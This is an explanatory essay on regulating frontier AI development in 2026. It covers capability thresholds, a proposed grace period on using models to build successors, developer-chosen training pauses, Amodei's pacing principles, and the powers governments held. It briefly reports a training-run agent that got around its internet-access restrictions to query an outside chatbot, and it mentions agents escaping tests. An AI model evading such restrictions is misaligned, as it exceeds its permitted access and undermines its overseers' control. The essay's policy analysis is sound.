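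A legislature could avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance what should happen at each threshold. Officials would then only have to establish whether a threshold had been crossed, and the company would know what to expect. This works for dangers that lawmakers can describe beforehand, but they would still have to leave officials some discretion for the others.

The law could also allow more time for decisions by slowing the use of AI models to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a "grace period" of about 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a significantly more powerful new model for this purpose, except for narrow work such as safety. A regulator could extend the period. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version.

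If each model has to wait 60 days before helping to build its successor, at most six handovers can happen a year, no matter how quickly AI does the work. A 90-day wait allows four, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The rule would guarantee people time to examine every major model, but it wouldn't limit how much better each model is than the last, so a regulator would also need capability thresholds.

### Pauses that developers chose themselves

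Until governments create such rules, developers decide when to slow down. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This weakened the commitment in a close race, where it would have mattered most.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face intrusion. The pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources to safety at the same time. In September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing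 and use of its most capable models. The company said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Incidents triggered both pauses, and OpenAI decided when each would end. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had made a general decision to do either. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk, as the intrusion into Hugging Face had shown.

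Exame also reports that Lean and Mathlib, two communities of mathematicians and programmers, say they have formally verified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that a mathematician produced with Claude's help. Outsiders can therefore confirm at least one striking capability, but a correct proof is not evidence that the model will obey its operators.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.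 The delay does not apply to smaller research runs, which continue.

This was a better trigger than an accident, but Anthropic both set the standard and judges its own compliance. A competitor also loses nothing by carrying on. These pauses show that companies can slow down without a law, but not that a company would do so for a year, or when a rival was about to overtake it.

### The call for coordinated pacing

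Amodei's answer is to make all developers slow down together. In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI development, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while maintaining its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development.

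Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block the release of dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.
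- The law would hold back the most capable models until safety caught up.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as a call for guardrails. Amodei considers a moratorium infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

To implement the fifth principle, the law could limit the compute that companies use to develop new capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models above capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the thresholds, which a regulator would set. A compute limit is easier to check but becomes less effective as training methods improve. A capability threshold doesn't have this weakness, but officials have to measure the capability, and Anthropic's disputed factor of two shows how hard that can be.

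This law would give one federal regulator considerable power over developers. But Amodei would also spread oversight among auditors and embedded evaluators, and let states impose stricter rules. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. Others could therefore still act if the regulator missed a danger.

OpenAI's response was vaguer. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to control the risks at one level before moving to the next, but the proposal doesn't say who would decide whether they had. UA.News notes that Altman and Brockman did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

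David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a leading company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. Critics saw new support for the accusation in October 2026, when somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. Suspicion is reasonable when a company helps write rules for its own industry, though thresholds that apply only to the most capable models would spare smaller competitors.

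In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes the opposite complaint, that the plan is too weak. He objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law requiring every developer to match them could still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

### Marks of an extraordinary intervention

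Any power to stop a developer could do harm in the wrong hands. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to judge how much justification such a power needs. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has of these marks:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that officials expect instead of harm that has occurred.
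- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

They think each of these marks makes an intervention harder to justify, but they don't reject every intervention that has one. A precautionary restriction is also harder to justify if a less restrictive alternative, such as better defences, would work.

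| Intervention | Precautionary? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a developer after its agents attack others, under an existing law | Mostly no | No | No |
| Blocking a model at a threshold set under Amodei's law | Yes | Yes for misuse, no for loss of control | No |
| The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Partly: existing law, but no published evidence |
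| Banning open-weight release by emergency decree | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their test for misuse, where a criminal does the harm and the AI company only makes the tool. But if a company loses control of its own agents and they escape from its tests, the company is responsible, so the test's criterion about responsibility no longer counts against a restriction. Intervening against an unsafe training project may therefore need less justification than keeping a model from the public.

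An expiry date protects against abuse and makes precaution easier to accept, because the government has to return with evidence after a set time. But if the legislature is deadlocked, a power that might still be necessary can lapse. Suppose lawmakers have only a 30% chance each year of passing anything on the subject. Even if most of them want to keep a power that needs a vote every year, it has only a 0.2% chance of surviving five renewals (0.3⁵). A power that lasts until they repeal it has a 17% chance of surviving for five years (0.7⁵), even if most of them want to end it.

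Legislative renewal brings an emergency measure back into the normal process. The first order could be short and lapse automatically, like the thirty-day emergency changes in MIRI's draft treaty, and longer extensions could require a vote and published findings from independent evaluators. But Narayanan and Kapoor blame the American government's weakness partly on its many veto points, so renewal might fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

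Court review requires officials to give reasons and gives the people they restrict a chance to respond. But courts can be too slow, as they were in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Judges are also better at deciding whether an official followed the law than whether a model is dangerous.

None of these safeguards helps a company that is restricted because of harm somebody else might do. To help that company, lawmakers have to narrow the restriction itself. The safeguards also all depend on the government obeying a court or giving up a power when it expires, so they are weakest against a government that could use AI to carry out a coup.

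### The powers that governments had

By late 2026 some governments could act against a dangerous model, but they had few ways to stop one before training ended. The European Union has the clearest formal power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This gives the Commission strong influence over companies that want European customers, but the Commission cannot directly stop a training run in California or control a model that a company never offers in Europe.

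Illinois and New York have passed their own laws, so American developers face more than one authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. These requirements mainly spread knowledge of what developers are doing, which others can use to put pressure on them.

The White House relied on a voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order imposes no duties on private parties. It also makes "super intelligence" useless as a threshold for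 tighter control, because for now the term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence".

After Trump met with the companies, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that he had created a Super Intelligence Force. The force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) says Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise, but it would also let the largest developers set standards for themselves and perhaps for their smaller competitors.

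Officials and the six companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and the companies aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance.

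| Power | Could it stop a dangerous project? | Does it spread oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It can remove a model from the European market | Yes, by adding a regulator outside the United States |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not directly | Yes, through published plans and incident reports |
| White House accord | Only if the company agrees | Somewhat, through auditors and board committees |
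| American export controls | They can cut off foreigners' access, and in June this led Anthropic to switch off two models | No |

Officials used the strongest American power in the table without publishing their evidence, and that power covers access to models, not their training. The arrangements with more outside scrutiny depend on companies' consent or mainly provide information. A law with published thresholds could combine scrutiny with the authority to stop a project, but Congress had not passed one. If Anthropic resumes in January as planned, it could start training its next model before the accord's minimum standards are due.
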